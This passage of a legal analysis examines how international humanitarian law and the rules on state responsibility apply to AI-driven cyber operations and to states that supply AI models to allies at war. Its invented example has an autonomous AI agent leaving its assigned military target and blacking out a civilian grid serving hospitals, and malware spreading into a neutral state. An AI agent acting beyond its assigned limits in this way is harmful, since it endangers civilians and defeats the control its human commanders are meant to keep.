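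The tallies are less certain than they look because sources can classify the same statement differently. Biggio and Kastelic place New Zealand among the restrictive states because it refers to loss of functionality "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". The page *Attack (international humanitarian law)* in the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online reference work hosted by CCDCOE, relies on the same statement to list New Zealand among the states that accept loss of function.

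The disagreement also matters less when foreseeable indirect harm counts as an effect of a cyber operation. Denmark, Finland, Norway, Switzerland and the United States are among the states that count it. If an operation cuts a hospital's electricity and intensive-care patients die as a result, their deaths are part of its effects. An ally that plans a blackout in a city with hospitals should therefore assume that it is planning an attack, even if it intends no damage to the grid.

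### Distinction, proportionality, precautions and the status of data

Under the principle of distinction, the ally may target only military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage. This test is harder to apply to networks because soldiers and civilians share them. Cyber Law Toolkit's *Military objectives* quotes Costa Rica's position that cyber infrastructure should be assessed part by part, at the lowest practical level. France considers a cyberattack unlawful if the attacker cannot contain its effects.

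Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Commanders must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that reduce civilian harm, and call off an attack once they expect the harm to be excessive.

All of these rules protect civilian "objects", and lawyers disagree about whether data is one. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought it is not, because an object in the ordinary sense is something visible and tangible. Only 11 states have taken up the question, and by Biggio and Kastelic's count, seven protect data as an object, two do not, and two want further study. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that leaving out essential civilian data, such as medical files, tax records and election lists, would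 defeat the purpose of the law.

Biggio and Kastelic give the example of malware aimed at a power grid that supplies two data centres, one running military simulations and the other storing social security records. If the malware deletes data without causing physical damage, a state with the narrow view of both "attack" and "object" would not call this an attack or count the lost records when assessing proportionality. A state with the wide view would call it an attack and count the records. Under the wide view, the attacker may also have to delete the military files rather than burn down the building, if deletion is less dangerous and would gain about the same advantage.

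Some lawyers would protect only essential data. Participants in the November 2025 workshop of the US Army Cyber Institute and the Netherlands Defence Academy discussed this compromise, and the Lieber Institute's account of the discussion criticises the test as impractical, partly because it is hard to tell when data stops being essential. A supplying state would be prudent to apply the wide view of both attack and data when it assesses its ally, since an operation that passes on the wide view will also pass on the narrower one.

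### Weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. An ally that is party to the Protocol cannot leave this determination to its supplier. A panel of lawyers reached that conclusion at a September 2025 symposium, saying that states that share AI capabilities must each meet their own obligations. Major Emily Bobenrieth, a US Army lawyer, describes the symposium in the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025).

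The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but its defence department requires legal review of weapons, including cyber weapons. Under the department's manual, some cyber capabilities are not weapons, so a general-purpose model could escape review. Even if other customers use the model for civilian work, a cyber command that adapts it to break into enemy networks should have it reviewed, because the command has acquired a new means of warfare. American policy on autonomous weapons also requires a review when the military modifies a system. Embedded engineers may change a model every week, so the ally needs to decide in advance which changes call for a new review.

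A favourable review does not bind other states. It also does not settle whether a particular attack is lawful, because that depends on the target and the circumstances.

### Ukraine's legal view and its practice

Ukraine is the closest real counterpart to the ally in the example. Its defence ministry is developing an internal Green Paper, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, so that its forces all use the same interpretation. Colonel Inna Zavorotko, who heads the ministry's International Law Division, describes the paper in the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026).

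Under the Green Paper, an operation is an attack if it injures or kills people, damages or destroys physical objects, or causes a loss of function so serious that the victim has to replace physical components. This is essentially the position of the majority of the Tallinn Manual's experts, who also accepted loss of function when it required new components, although Zavorotko calls it a middle position between theirs and a broader reading. Ukraine's ministry is therefore more cautious than France or Germany.

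Zavorotko applies the test to the December 2023 cyber operation against Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator. About 24 million customers lost mobile and internet service for two days, bank terminals and the relays for air-raid warnings stopped working, and early estimates put the cost at close to $100 million. She thinks the operation can plausibly count as an attack. But she does not mention whether Kyivstar had to replace hardware, and the Green Paper's test would seem to depend on that unless the outage caused injuries or physical damage. She treats energy infrastructure as civilian and attacks on it as prohibited, and adds that proportionality would still apply if there were reason to believe the military was using it.

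All of her examples are Russian operations. Ukraine's practice looks looser. Soesanto and Gajos (2025) write in *Offensive Cyber Operations and Combat Effectiveness After Ukraine* that Ukraine treats almost every civilian and government system in Russia's .ru domain as a permissible target, including banks, pharmacies and theatres. They think this is likely unlawful under the prevailing European reading of the law, and they note that Western governments have kept quiet about it.

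Some of the targets are easy to justify. In July 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service and hacker groups attacked Gaskar, a Russian drone supplier. One group claimed to have copied and deleted 47 terabytes of data and disabled the production line. A drone factory is a plausible military objective, but a pharmacy is not. Flooding a pharmacy's website with traffic may not amount to an attack, in which case no proportionality assessment would be needed. But Article 48 of the Protocol requires states to direct all their military operations against military objectives. Some lawyers doubt that this wider duty is customary law, which could help a state outside the Protocol, but Ukraine and Russia are both parties.

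### Viasat and the rights of uninvolved states

Hours before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, malware called AcidRain wiped modems on KA-SAT, a satellite internet network run by the American company Viasat. Soesanto and Gajos put the number of modems at 30,000. Ukraine's armed forces used some of them for command and control.

Many victims had no connection to the war. In France, nearly 9,000 subscribers of one provider lost their internet connection, and the attack affected nearly a third of another European provider's 40,000 subscribers. A German energy company lost remote monitoring of more than 5,800 wind turbines. The network disruption lasted over two weeks. The European Union and more than 20 governments attributed the malware to Russia.

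Zavorotko considers the Russian operation an indiscriminate attack. Ukrainian officials said it had no tactical impact because the army had prepared other networks. This does not settle whether the operation was legal, because proportionality depends on what the attacker expected beforehand. The stronger argument against Russia is that the malware destroyed civilian modems in several countries as well as military ones.

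France and Germany were not parties to the war, so their complaint would not have to rest on the law of armed conflict. They could argue that the operation violated their sovereignty. How far that argument reaches depends on a dispute that Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, divides into three camps:

| Position | Main supporters | When a cyber operation violates sovereignty |
|---|---|---|
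| Access is enough | France, the African Union | On any unauthorised access to systems in another state |
| Effects are necessary | The Tallinn Manual's experts, Japan, most Western states | On physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions |
| No commitment to the rule | The United Kingdom, the United States | Britain does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule; the United States has avoided a clear position |

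Kurosaki, a Japanese international lawyer, believes that customary law is moving towards the first position. The African Union speaks for 55 states, and governments that now treat AI model weights as strategic assets have a new reason to want protection against silent theft. He argues that accusations of constant violations by China and Russia, which both invoke sovereignty, do not undermine his view, because a state that denies an intrusion does not challenge the rule against it.

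Britain openly disputes that international law contains a rule of sovereignty that cyber intrusions can violate. Customary law depends on the practice of the states most affected by it, and two leading cyber powers have not endorsed the rule. The law on intrusion without damage therefore remains unsettled, and a lawyer has to ask which state would be complaining. Britain relies on the rule against intervention, which requires coercion, so it would struggle to describe accidental spillover as unlawful. France could object to an AI agent that merely passed through a French server on its way to the enemy.

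An ally whose operation disables systems in an uninvolved state cannot excuse its own negligence as force majeure, which covers irresistible or unforeseen events that make compliance impossible. In the First World War, German airmen bombed La Chaux-de-Fonds and a French airman bombed Porrentruy, both in Switzerland. In each case the belligerent state attributed the bombing to the airmen's negligence and promised to punish them and pay for the damage. An ally whose malware escapes into a neutral network is in much the same position as those states.

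### What AI changes

Participants in the November 2025 workshop disagreed about whether AI changes cyber operations only in degree or may eventually require lawyers to revisit their conclusions. Either way, AI makes the rules on attacks harder to apply, because those rules depend on what a commander expects to happen.

A person who releases malware that uses a model to rewrite its own code may not know what it will do a day later. The commander could ask an embedded engineer, but according to the Lieber Institute's account of the workshop, current testing methods often cannot provide much more certainty. A commander with seconds to act has fewer feasible precautions, so it can be reasonable to rely on a model's output without checking it. But staff may also skip the check out of habit when they do have time.

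Marques, a law and cybersecurity researcher at Leeds Beckett University, would assess state responsibility by effects, causation and reasonable foreseeability, because nobody can reliably reconstruct intent when an opaque system acts. If a state deploys an AI system without adequate testing or supervision, he would treat harm from its predictable behaviour as foreseeable. He cites Stuxnet, which spread beyond the industrial systems it was reportedly designed to hit, to show that a state releasing such malware can foresee that it may escape.

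His approach fits some rules better than others. The ban on disproportionate attacks depends on what the attacker expected, so an honest and careful commander can cause terrible harm without breaking it. Foreseeability matters more in the rules on precautions, which cover what the commander should have tried to find out. The panel at the 2025 symposium reached a similar view, concluding that commanders who use autonomous systems must watch for signs of unintended behaviour and decide in real time whether continued use is lawful. Unexpected behaviour may therefore excuse a commander the first time, but is much less likely to do so the second time.

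### Common mistakes

Lawyers sometimes confuse two kinds of proportionality. Under the law of self-defence, they compare the defensive force as a whole with the attack that the state is resisting. Under the law of armed conflict, they compare the expected civilian harm from one attack with its military advantage, so an attack can be disproportionate even when the defensive force as a whole is proportionate.

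Another mistake is to stop the analysis after finding that an operation was not an attack. The operation may still have been aimed at a civilian target or breached the rights of a third state. The United States also holds that destroying enemy property requires imperative military necessity even when the destruction is not part of an attack.

Finally, Article 52 of Additional Protocol I expressly forbids reprisals against civilian objects, so an invader's missile strikes on power stations do not justify a cyberattack on the invader's civilian grid.

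### The invented example

The ally in the example is defending itself against invasion, so it may use force against the enemy and enter the enemy's networks. The remaining questions are whether the operation complied with the law of armed conflict and whether it violated the rights of the uninvolved state.

The Day 10 operation was lawful. The air defences' logistics system is a military objective under any interpretation, and disabling it offers a definite advantage. The facts include no harm to civilians. The operation would satisfy the rules whether or not it was technically an attack.

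The Day 18 power cut is the hardest to classify. On the French test it was an attack if the enemy had to repair or restart anything to bring the power back. On the Israeli test, or the Green Paper's, nine hours without electricity would not be enough on its own. The cut would still be an attack on those two tests if the ally could foresee that patients at the two hospitals would be injured or die.

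Even if the power cut was an attack, it is unclear whether the ally directed it at a civilian object. The ally will say that its commanders chose a military target and the agent departed from it by accident. The enemy will reply that the agent's choices are the ally's own conduct, so the ally selected the grid. The ally's argument is stronger. If a missile veers off course, we cannot conclude that its crew targeted the building it hits, and attributing the result to the state does not mean that anyone decided to attack the grid. The missile comparison becomes weaker the more freedom the ally gave the agent to choose targets.

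The case therefore depends on what precautions the ally took. The lawyer should ask whether the ally had tested the agent on networks connected to civilian systems, whether it had blocked access to the grid, and whether anyone able to stop the agent was monitoring it. If the ally gave the agent a goal and left it unsupervised for nine hours, it probably breached its duty of care. If it had tested the agent and set technical limits that failed unexpectedly, it may not have broken any rule.

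The Day 33 repetition was unlawful. The ally chose the grid deliberately and knew from Day 18 which hospitals would lose power. Nothing in the facts suggests that the grid was a military objective. If it did supply a military base, the ally would have to show that the military advantage justified the harm to 200,000 people and that it could not have isolated the base's supply. Even if the operation did not count as an attack, it would still be unlawful, because Article 48 forbids directing military operations at civilian objects. This operation also matters most to the supplying state, which has its own duty to ensure respect for the law of war.

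On Day 40 the injured party is the uninvolved state. The malware spread there and disabled 4,000 modems, which would violate that state's sovereignty on both the French and the Tallinn approaches. Article 21 does not clearly help the ally, and the ally would struggle to plead an unforeseen event because the malware spreads by itself. The ally probably committed a wrongful act against the uninvolved state, even if the original operation was lawful against the enemy. The enemy could have a separate complaint if the malware was an attack that the ally could not confine to military systems.

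### If the ally is the aggressor

If the ally had started the war, it could not rely on Article 51, or on Article 21, which requires a lawful measure of self-defence. The Day 10 operation would then be unlawful, because the ally would have no right to use force against the enemy or to enter its networks. The air defence system would still be a legitimate target under the law of armed conflict, and the soldiers who disabled it would not commit a war crime merely by doing so.

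An aggressor also could not justify its cyber campaign as a countermeasure or by pleading necessity. Under the International Law Commission's Article 26, no circumstance can justify breaching a peremptory norm, a rule from which states may never depart, and the Commission includes the ban on aggression among these norms.

The dispute over precautions on Day 18 would no longer decide whether the ally had acted unlawfully towards the enemy, but it would still affect whether the ally had also broken the law of armed conflict. The Day 33 attack would be unlawful under both bodies of law. The uninvolved state's claim over Day 40 would hardly change, because it never depended on who started the war.

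A state that supplies a defender has to watch for particular operations that break international law, but if the ally is the aggressor, even the most precise strike on a military system is a wrongful act that the supplying state may have assisted.

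## Deciding whether the supplying state assisted a wrongful act

If an ally's operation was wrongful, Article 16 of the ILC Articles determines whether the supplying state is responsible for assisting it. The supplying state is responsible if it assisted "with knowledge of the circumstances" of the wrongful act and the act would also have been wrongful had the supplying state committed it. Rule 18 of the Tallinn Manual applies the same test to cyber operations. If both conditions are met, the supplying state is responsible only for its assistance, and the ally remains responsible for the operation.

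Article 16 went somewhat beyond settled law when the Commission drafted it, but the International Court of Justice (ICJ) accepted it as customary law in its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide. In *Intelligence Sharing in Multinational Military Operations and Complicity under International Law*, Milanovic (2021) notes that the practice behind the rule is far from uniform, but that no state has formally opposed it since the Commission finished its work. A government facing a claim will therefore do better to dispute the rule's conditions than its existence.

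### The link between the help and the operation

Almost anything of practical use can be aid, including weapons, money, bases, intelligence and technical support, so access to a model capable of offensive cyber operations qualifies. Political approval and declining to criticise the ally normally do not count as aid.

The help need not have been essential, but it is less clear how much it must contribute. One passage of the commentary requires a significant contribution, while another accepts help that contributed only to a minor degree. In *Aiding and Assisting*, a Chatham House guide for governments, Moynihan (2016) prefers "significant", partly because the Commission used that word again in 2011 in a parallel rule for international organisations.

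In one of her examples, a state lets another state's aircraft refuel at its base on the way to an unlawful attack. This contributes significantly to the attack, which would be much harder without the stop. At the other end of the range, a state gives ten jeeps for traffic policing, which frees other jeeps that the police then use to abuse a rebel group, but the link is probably too remote.

A model that finds a way into a network and carries out the attack resembles the base, and the supplier cannot defend itself by arguing that the ally might have managed without the model. A model that translates captured documents, leaving the ally's officers more time to plan unlawful attacks, is more like the jeeps. Even then, Moynihan thinks that if the supplier knew the ally would divert the freed resources to unlawful ends, that knowledge would itself suggest a link between the assistance and the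 wrongful act.

### An act that would be wrongful for the supplier too

A state cannot use Article 16 to hold a supplier to a treaty that the supplier never joined. If the ally's operation breaches only a trade agreement between the ally and the enemy, the supplier is not responsible for helping. But as Milanovic explains, the two states' obligations need only have the same content, so they can come from different treaties, or from a treaty for one state and customary law for the other.

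The requirement that the act would also be unlawful if the supplier did it rarely protects a supplier in wartime, because the main rules on targeting are customary and bind all states. It matters more when a rule is disputed or does not bind every state. The ban on reprisals against civilian objects is in Additional Protocol I, and its status as custom is disputed, so a supplier outside the Protocol could argue that an ally's reprisal would not have been unlawful for the supplier itself. Britain, which does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule, could make a similar argument if its ally's agent passed through a French server without damaging it. But a customary rule binds a state that merely disagrees with it, unless the state objected persistently while the rule was forming, which weakens Britain's argument.

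### What the supplying state must know

Most disputes will be about what the supplier knew. The supplier always knows that its ally is at war and will use the model to fight. According to Moynihan, most commentators require knowledge of the specific illegality, for example that the recipient will use certain weapons for indiscriminate attacks. On this view, the supplier is not responsible if its ally could have achieved its aim lawfully but chose unlawful means. Others think the supplier need only know the facts that make the act unlawful.

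Whether a supplier must know that the act is illegal, or only know the facts, makes no difference when the law is clear, but the law on cyber operations is often unclear. Suppose a supplier knew that its ally would encrypt a bank's records but believed, as several governments do, that an operation without physical damage is not an attack. It knew every relevant fact but could plausibly deny knowing that the act was illegal. Ignorance of the law is generally no excuse, so this argument is unlikely to help a supplier much unless the rule is genuinely contested.

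Actual knowledge or near certainty satisfies the knowledge requirement of Article 16. Roberto Ago, who led the Commission's early work on the Articles, gave the example of West Germany, which in 1958 let the United States send aircraft from German airfields to Lebanon for a military intervention. Scholars have since argued that the Germans must have been practically certain how the Americans would use the airfields.

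Negligence by the supplying state is not enough to make it responsible for assisting a wrongful act. During the drafting, the Netherlands proposed extending responsibility to a state that "should have known", but the Commission did not adopt the proposal. According to the commentary, a state giving aid does not normally assume the risk that the recipient will misuse it. A supplier that knows AI agents sometimes stray from their targets knows of a risk, which is well short of knowing that a particular unlawful attack will follow.

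Wilful blindness falls between certainty and negligence. Moynihan defines it as a deliberate effort to avoid knowing about illegality in the face of credible evidence. Neither Article 16 nor the commentary mentions it. She borrows the idea from criminal law, which treats defendants as knowing the truth if they suspect it but avoid confirming it in order to deny it later. She would apply it with caution, because allegations in the press may be disputed and officials may not have seen them. Court judgments, fact-finding reports and independent monitors on the ground are much harder to ignore.

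Article 16 does not oblige a supplying state to investigate its ally. But if its government receives credible evidence of illegality and does not follow it up, a court may conclude that the government did not want to find out.

An official's knowledge counts as the state's knowledge. Milanovic stresses that rank is irrelevant, so a junior intelligence officer's knowledge can be enough even if ministers are unaware of it. This matters for governments that supply AI models because officials in many different roles may receive relevant information. A liaison officer may hear of a planned strike, a licensing official may read a company's incident report, and a government laboratory may have measured how often the model leaves its assigned target. Company employees' knowledge does not count as the state's unless they are acting for the state or pass the information on to it.

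Courts usually have to infer what a government knew. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the ICJ found that Albania must have known about the mines in its waters, since nobody could have laid them so close to the coast unnoticed. Moynihan warns that a court might in practice ask what a government ought to have known, especially when the wrong is serious and reports about it are easy to find.

### The dispute over intent

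The text of Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but the commentary also requires the help to be given "with a view to" facilitating the wrongful act, and it excludes responsibility unless the relevant state organ intended to facilitate that act. Lawyers have long argued about this discrepancy.

Those who think knowledge is enough give the example of a state that sells weapons knowing that the buyer will commit war crimes with them. They argue that it would be absurd for the seller to escape responsibility because it wanted only the money. They also point to criminal law, under which an official can be guilty of complicity based on knowledge. If state responsibility required a worse state of mind, an official could go to prison for an act for which the state bore no responsibility. Finally, they argue that the text should prevail over the commentary because it received more scrutiny during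 the drafting.

The other camp reads the text and commentary together. Its members say that states regularly help partners with poor records, and that a rule based on knowledge alone would deter useful cooperation, for example against terrorism. They also doubt that all states would have agreed to a stricter rule. The United States asked the Commission to make the intent requirement clear and to interpret it narrowly. According to a UN record of an early drafting debate, one member disagreed, thinking intent so hard to prove that it should only aggravate responsibility.

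Moynihan concludes that the better view requires intent as well as knowledge, but the commentary does not define intent. She turns to the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, under which people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. If that definition applied, a supplier who was nearly certain of the unlawful use would also have intended it.

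Milanovic reaches much the same result more directly. He calls the choice between knowledge and intent a false dilemma and argues that Article 16 covers any of three states of mind. The first is direct intent, where the supplier wants to facilitate the wrong. The second is indirect intent, where the supplier is practically certain that its help will facilitate the wrong. The third is wilful blindness, but only if the state would have had indirect intent had it not deliberately avoided learning the facts.

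A strict reading, under which the supplier must aim to facilitate the wrongful act, remains possible, and few governments have stated a position. That reading would excuse almost every supplier, since allies rarely help each other for the sake of the illegality, and a government lawyer would be rash to rely on it. It is safer to advise that a supplier meets the test if it is nearly certain that its ally will commit the wrongful act, even if it regrets that outcome.

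The Bosnian Genocide judgment does not settle the dispute over whether knowledge is enough to make an assisting state responsible. The ICJ was applying the Genocide Convention's ban on complicity, and it used Article 16 by analogy because Serbia had helped an armed group, not another state. It held that an accomplice must at least act knowingly, which in that case meant being aware of the killers' intent to destroy the group. It found Serbia not complicit because there was no proof that its authorities were clearly aware of the genocide, which the Bosnian Serbs had decided on shortly before they carried it out.

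Serbia lost on the duty to prevent genocide, where it was enough that the state should have been aware of a serious risk. A supplying state can likewise defeat a claim of assistance but lose on a duty with a lower threshold.

### When a company's supply becomes the state's help

The claimant has to identify something the government did, because a company's decision to sell access to a model is not, in itself, assistance from the state.

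A government clearly gives aid if it buys access to a model and passes it to the ally, or if it pays the company to serve the ally. Financial backing, such as an export credit guarantee, can also count as aid. If the government instructs the company to supply the model, the supply is the state's own conduct under Article 8.

Export licences are harder to classify as assistance. A state organ grants the licence, usually after assessing the customer, and the company could not lawfully supply the model without it. A government could still argue that a licence only lifts a domestic ban and leaves the company free to sell or not. In its suit against Germany over arms for Israel, Nicaragua lists the authorisation of exports among the forms of aid it wants stopped. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Order of 30 April 2024* (2024), Germany answered that its licensing standards were strict. The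 summary records no argument that Germany had no part in the exporters' sales. A supplying state should therefore assume that a licence is aid, and that exempting an ally from a general restriction on foreign access is too.

If no licence was needed and the government did nothing, the traditional view is that Article 16 does not apply, because aid must be a positive act. The International Court of Justice distinguished complicity from failure to prevent on the same basis in its Bosnian Genocide judgment. Some scholars question the traditional view, including Vaughan Lowe, who would treat a failure to apply mandatory sanctions as aid. For now, a government that fails to stop a company is more likely to face a claim for lack of due diligence than one for aid under Article 16.

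Hosted access blurs the line between acting and failing to act. A ministry that licensed a year of access in January does nothing new in June, but the service it licensed is still running. If the government arranged or authorised the service and could end it, the better view is that the government is still helping. The argument is weaker if the company acted alone and the government only heard about it afterwards.

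### Purpose-built tools and continuing access

Suppose a company adapts a general-purpose model to the control software of one power company's substations. The original and adapted models could each cause the same blackout, so supplying either may be an equally significant contribution, but the suppliers' knowledge differs. A company that builds a tool for one civilian grid knows the target, and a government that approved the work will struggle to deny knowing what the tool was for. The supplier of a general-purpose model, which has many lawful uses, normally knows only that misuse is possible.

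A state that supplies a general-purpose model may know less about its ally's plans than one that builds a tool for a specific attack, but it can lose that legal advantage as it learns more. If the ally has used the model against power grids three times and announces a fourth attack, the supplier knows as much as if it had built a tool for attacking power grids.

The timing of the help also depends on the form of supply. Article 14 of the ILC Articles distinguishes acts that are complete when a state performs them, even if their effects last, from continuing acts, which extend for as long as they go on. A transfer of model weights is a completed act, so the test is what the supplying state knew on the day of the transfer. A report of abuse a month later does not make the transfer retroactively wrongful. Later updates, technical advice or replacement files are new acts of aid, and the government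 must judge each by what it knows at that time.

Hosting a model for an ally is a continuing act, so what the supplier knows on each day matters. Moynihan advises assisting states to keep reviewing their own liability as the facts develop, and notes that a court will more readily presume knowledge if a breach continues. A supplier that keeps control of the model therefore takes on more legal exposure over time than one that hands over the files and has no further involvement.

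Transferring model weights gives the supplying state less of an advantage than it may seem to, because a government that gives up any ability to intervene has to be confident about the ally beforehand. If the ally was already attacking civilian systems when it received the weights, the supplier may have been practically certain that another attack would follow, and it can do nothing afterwards to limit the damage.

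### Control over the ally and help with serious breaches

Under Article 17, a state that directs and controls another's wrongful act is responsible for the act itself, subject to Article 16's conditions on knowledge and wrongfulness. According to the commentary, control means domination over the conduct, beyond mere oversight or influence, and direction means actual operative direction, beyond incitement or suggestion. A supplier that can switch off its ally's best weapon has influence, but it would come within Article 17 only if it used that power to dictate a particular unlawful operation to an ally that had no real choice.

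Article 41 concerns serious breaches of peremptory norms, such as aggression and genocide. States must cooperate to end such a breach by lawful means, must not recognise the resulting situation as lawful, and must not help to maintain it. Unlike Article 16, Article 41 also covers help given after the breach. If the ally had invaded its neighbour, annexed a province and then used a hosted model to secure the occupation government's networks, the supplier would be helping to maintain the annexation even if the ally never used the model in an attack.

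The article does not mention knowledge. The Commission thought it hardly conceivable that a state would fail to notice a serious breach by another state. A supplier in that position therefore cannot expect the argument about intent to succeed, and it will have to argue that the ally did not commit aggression.

### Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions

All four Geneva Conventions of 1949 begin with a promise "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions in all circumstances. On the narrow reading, each state must ensure respect only by its own forces and officials, and by others under its authority. The United States took this position in 2016, when Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, rejected the wider reading and said that, as a matter of policy, his government encouraged its partners to comply.

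On the broad reading, every state must also use its influence over the belligerents, including its allies. The ICJ's order of April 2024 supports this reading. The Court wrote that each party to the Conventions must ensure compliance whether or not it is a party to the specific conflict, and that this obligation also comes from the general principles of humanitarian law. In her declaration on the order, Judge Cleveland wrote that the obligation requires suppliers to proactively find out whether there is a risk that the recipient will use the weapons to commit violations.

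Germany argued more narrowly in the case that any such duty does not oblige an outside state to stop all military support to a belligerent. This is compatible with much of the broad reading, which requires suppliers to take care over what they send but does not ban supply to states at war.

The choice of reading matters because the broad one lowers the threshold. Article 16 requires near certainty, whereas the duty Cleveland describes arises once there is a risk. Milanovic also finds complicity rules within humanitarian law that cover risk-taking when violations are serious and that apply to help for armed groups as well as states. The duty is not limited to arms, so a supplier cannot avoid it on the ground that a model is software. The Fourth Convention itself protects civilian hospitals, and Additional Protocol I, which contains most of the rules on targeting, repeats the duty for its own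 parties.

### The Arms Trade Treaty and software

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 seems the natural treaty to apply to a dispute about military supplies. Article 6 forbids a state from authorising a transfer if it knows at the time that the recipient would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks directed against civilian objects. Under Article 7, the exporter must also assess the risk of serious violations and refuse the export if an overriding risk remains after it considers measures to reduce it.

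The Arms Trade Treaty covers eight categories of conventional arms: battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, large-calibre artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, missiles and their launchers, and small arms and light weapons. Some of its rules also cover ammunition and components from which a recipient could assemble such arms. A model that breaks into networks falls outside these categories. Hosted access fits even less well, because nothing in the listed categories crosses a border. The United States, where the leading developers are based, signed the treaty but never ratified it.

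Since 2019, the munitions list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, has included software specially designed or modified for military offensive cyber operations. A tool that a company builds for an ally's cyber command could meet that description. A general-purpose model probably does not, at least until someone adapts it. The list is a political commitment that states carry out through domestic law, so a breach of it is not automatically a wrong against the victim. Export controls can still provide useful evidence, since the government learns from a licence application what the customer wants the software for.

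### Nicaragua v. Germany

The leading test case on a supplying state's responsibility is Nicaragua's suit against Germany at the ICJ, filed on 1 March 2024 over Germany's support for Israel in Gaza. Nicaragua alleged that Germany had failed to prevent genocide and violations of humanitarian law and had also assisted them. It asked the Court to order Germany to immediately suspend military aid that Israel used or could use for serious violations.

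On 30 April 2024, the International Court of Justice refused, by fifteen votes to one, Nicaragua's request for provisional measures against Germany over its military exports to Israel. The order lists the facts Germany relied on. The value of export licences fell from about 200 million euros in October 2023 to about 1 million in March 2024, and 98 per cent of the licences granted since 7 October 2023 were for "other military equipment" rather than war weapons. Four licences in that period covered war weapons, including 3,000 portable anti-tank weapons. For each licence, the government assessed whether there was a clear risk that the recipient would use the item for genocide, crimes against humanity or grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions.

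The decision did not clear Germany, and the Court kept the case on its list. It also reminded all states of their obligations when they transfer arms to parties to a conflict. Judge Tladi added that Germany still had a duty of due diligence. Judge Iwasawa thought the licensing system appeared robust, and Judge Cleveland contrasted the evidence with that in a case about F-35 fighter parts, in which an appeal court had ruled against the Dutch government. Other supplying states can learn from this that Germany's documented review of each transfer and the sharp fall in its exports helped it at the urgent stage.

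Germany then challenged the Court's power to hear the case. Law for Palestine's *Nicaragua v. Germany before the ICJ* (2026), an advocacy group's guide to the proceedings, describes four main issues: whether a legal dispute existed when Nicaragua sued, whether the claims about racial discrimination and apartheid fall within the Court's jurisdiction, whether the facts are recent enough to be covered by Germany's acceptance of that jurisdiction, and whether the Court can proceed without Israel.

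Israel's absence from Nicaragua's case against Germany raises the question with the widest consequences. Under the Monetary Gold principle, the Court cannot decide a case if it would have to rule on the legal responsibility of an absent state. Assistance depends on a wrong by the assisted state, so the principle could block nearly every claim under Article 16 unless the ally is also before the Court. Vice-President Sebutinde accepted this objection in 2024. Völkerrechtsblog's *Nicaragua’s Suit against Germany May Be Good as Gold (Part I)* (2024) argues that Israel's absence does not prevent a ruling. Judge ad hoc Al-Khasawneh, the sole dissenter, questioned how the principle could apply to the duty to prevent genocide, which is the outside state's own duty. If the Court agrees with him but still applies the principle to assistance, suits against suppliers will probably concentrate on the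 duty to prevent genocide and on Common Article 1.

The Court heard both sides from 7 to 10 September 2026. Germany had suspended weapons exports to Israel for a few months in 2025 and then resumed them, according to *Germany asks UN top court to throw out Israel arms export case* (van den Berg, 2026). Van den Berg expected a decision on jurisdiction before the end of 2026, but none had appeared by early December. If the case continues, a final judgment is years away, so suppliers of AI models cannot wait for it.

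### Common mistakes

Moynihan argues that states do not admit earlier complicity by cutting off an ally, though governments sometimes hesitate for fear that they would. A state usually ends its help because the situation or its knowledge has changed, and it avoids responsibility by stopping at that point.

Under Article 16, the foreseeability of misuse is only evidence from which a court might infer knowledge. It matters more directly for Common Article 1, on the broad reading, and for the duty to prevent genocide. Critics of arms supplies tend to mistakenly treat any foreseeable misuse as assistance.

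Article 16 applies to one wrongful act at a time, so a supplier can be responsible for helping with one operation even if the ally's conduct is otherwise exemplary. A third error is therefore to ask whether the government trusts the ally in general.

### The invented example

If the supplying state licensed the company's service to the ally, the access counts as that state's aid. Because the model carried out the Day 10, Day 18 and Day 33 operations, this aid satisfies any test of contribution.

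Day 10 raises no issue of assistance, because the attack on the air defences' logistics system was lawful.

If the ally took poor precautions on Day 18, the power cut was wrongful, but the government did not know it was coming. It may have known of the risk that such agents can exceed their targets. The report on Day 20 does not change this, since a state must have the knowledge when it gives the help. The answer could be different if government testers had told the ministry before Day 1 that the agent regularly left its assigned networks, and the ministry also knew that the ally would run it unsupervised next to a civilian grid. Even then, near certainty would be hard to prove.

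The report changes the legal position for Day 33. From Day 20 the government knew that the model could black out 200,000 people, that two hospitals were on the affected grid, and that the ally had lost control of an agent. The government did not necessarily know that the ally would cause such a blackout on purpose. The accident is weak evidence that the ally planned to do so, so the result under Article 16 depends on what else officials learned between Day 20 and Day 33.

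| What the government had learned by Day 33 | Likely result under Article 16 |
|---|---|
| Only the company's report of an accident | Not responsible, because it knew of a risk and not of a planned attack |
| The report, and messages in which the ally's commanders praised the blackout and discussed another, which officials chose not to follow up | Possibly responsible through wilful blindness |
| A liaison officer's warning that the ally would cut the power again | Responsible if it left access open, unless a court required a purpose of facilitating the attack |
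| The same warning, after which the defence ministry asked the company to remove the setting that protected power grids | Responsible on almost any reading, because the request is strong evidence of intent |

Common Article 1 gives the enemy a better claim. On the broad reading, the supplying state should have responded to the report by asking the ally what had gone wrong and having the company block attacks on power grids. If it filed the report and did nothing for 13 days, it probably breached its duty to ensure respect for the law, even though it did not know of the plan. On the narrow reading, it had no duty to ensure that its ally's forces respected the law.

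Once the government learns that the ally caused the second blackout deliberately, it can no longer call the danger an accident, and any further attack on the grid would be very hard to defend. But no further attack occurs before access ends on Day 45. Article 16 requires a completed wrongful act, so leaving the service on for those 12 days is not assistance, though it may be another breach of Common Article 1.

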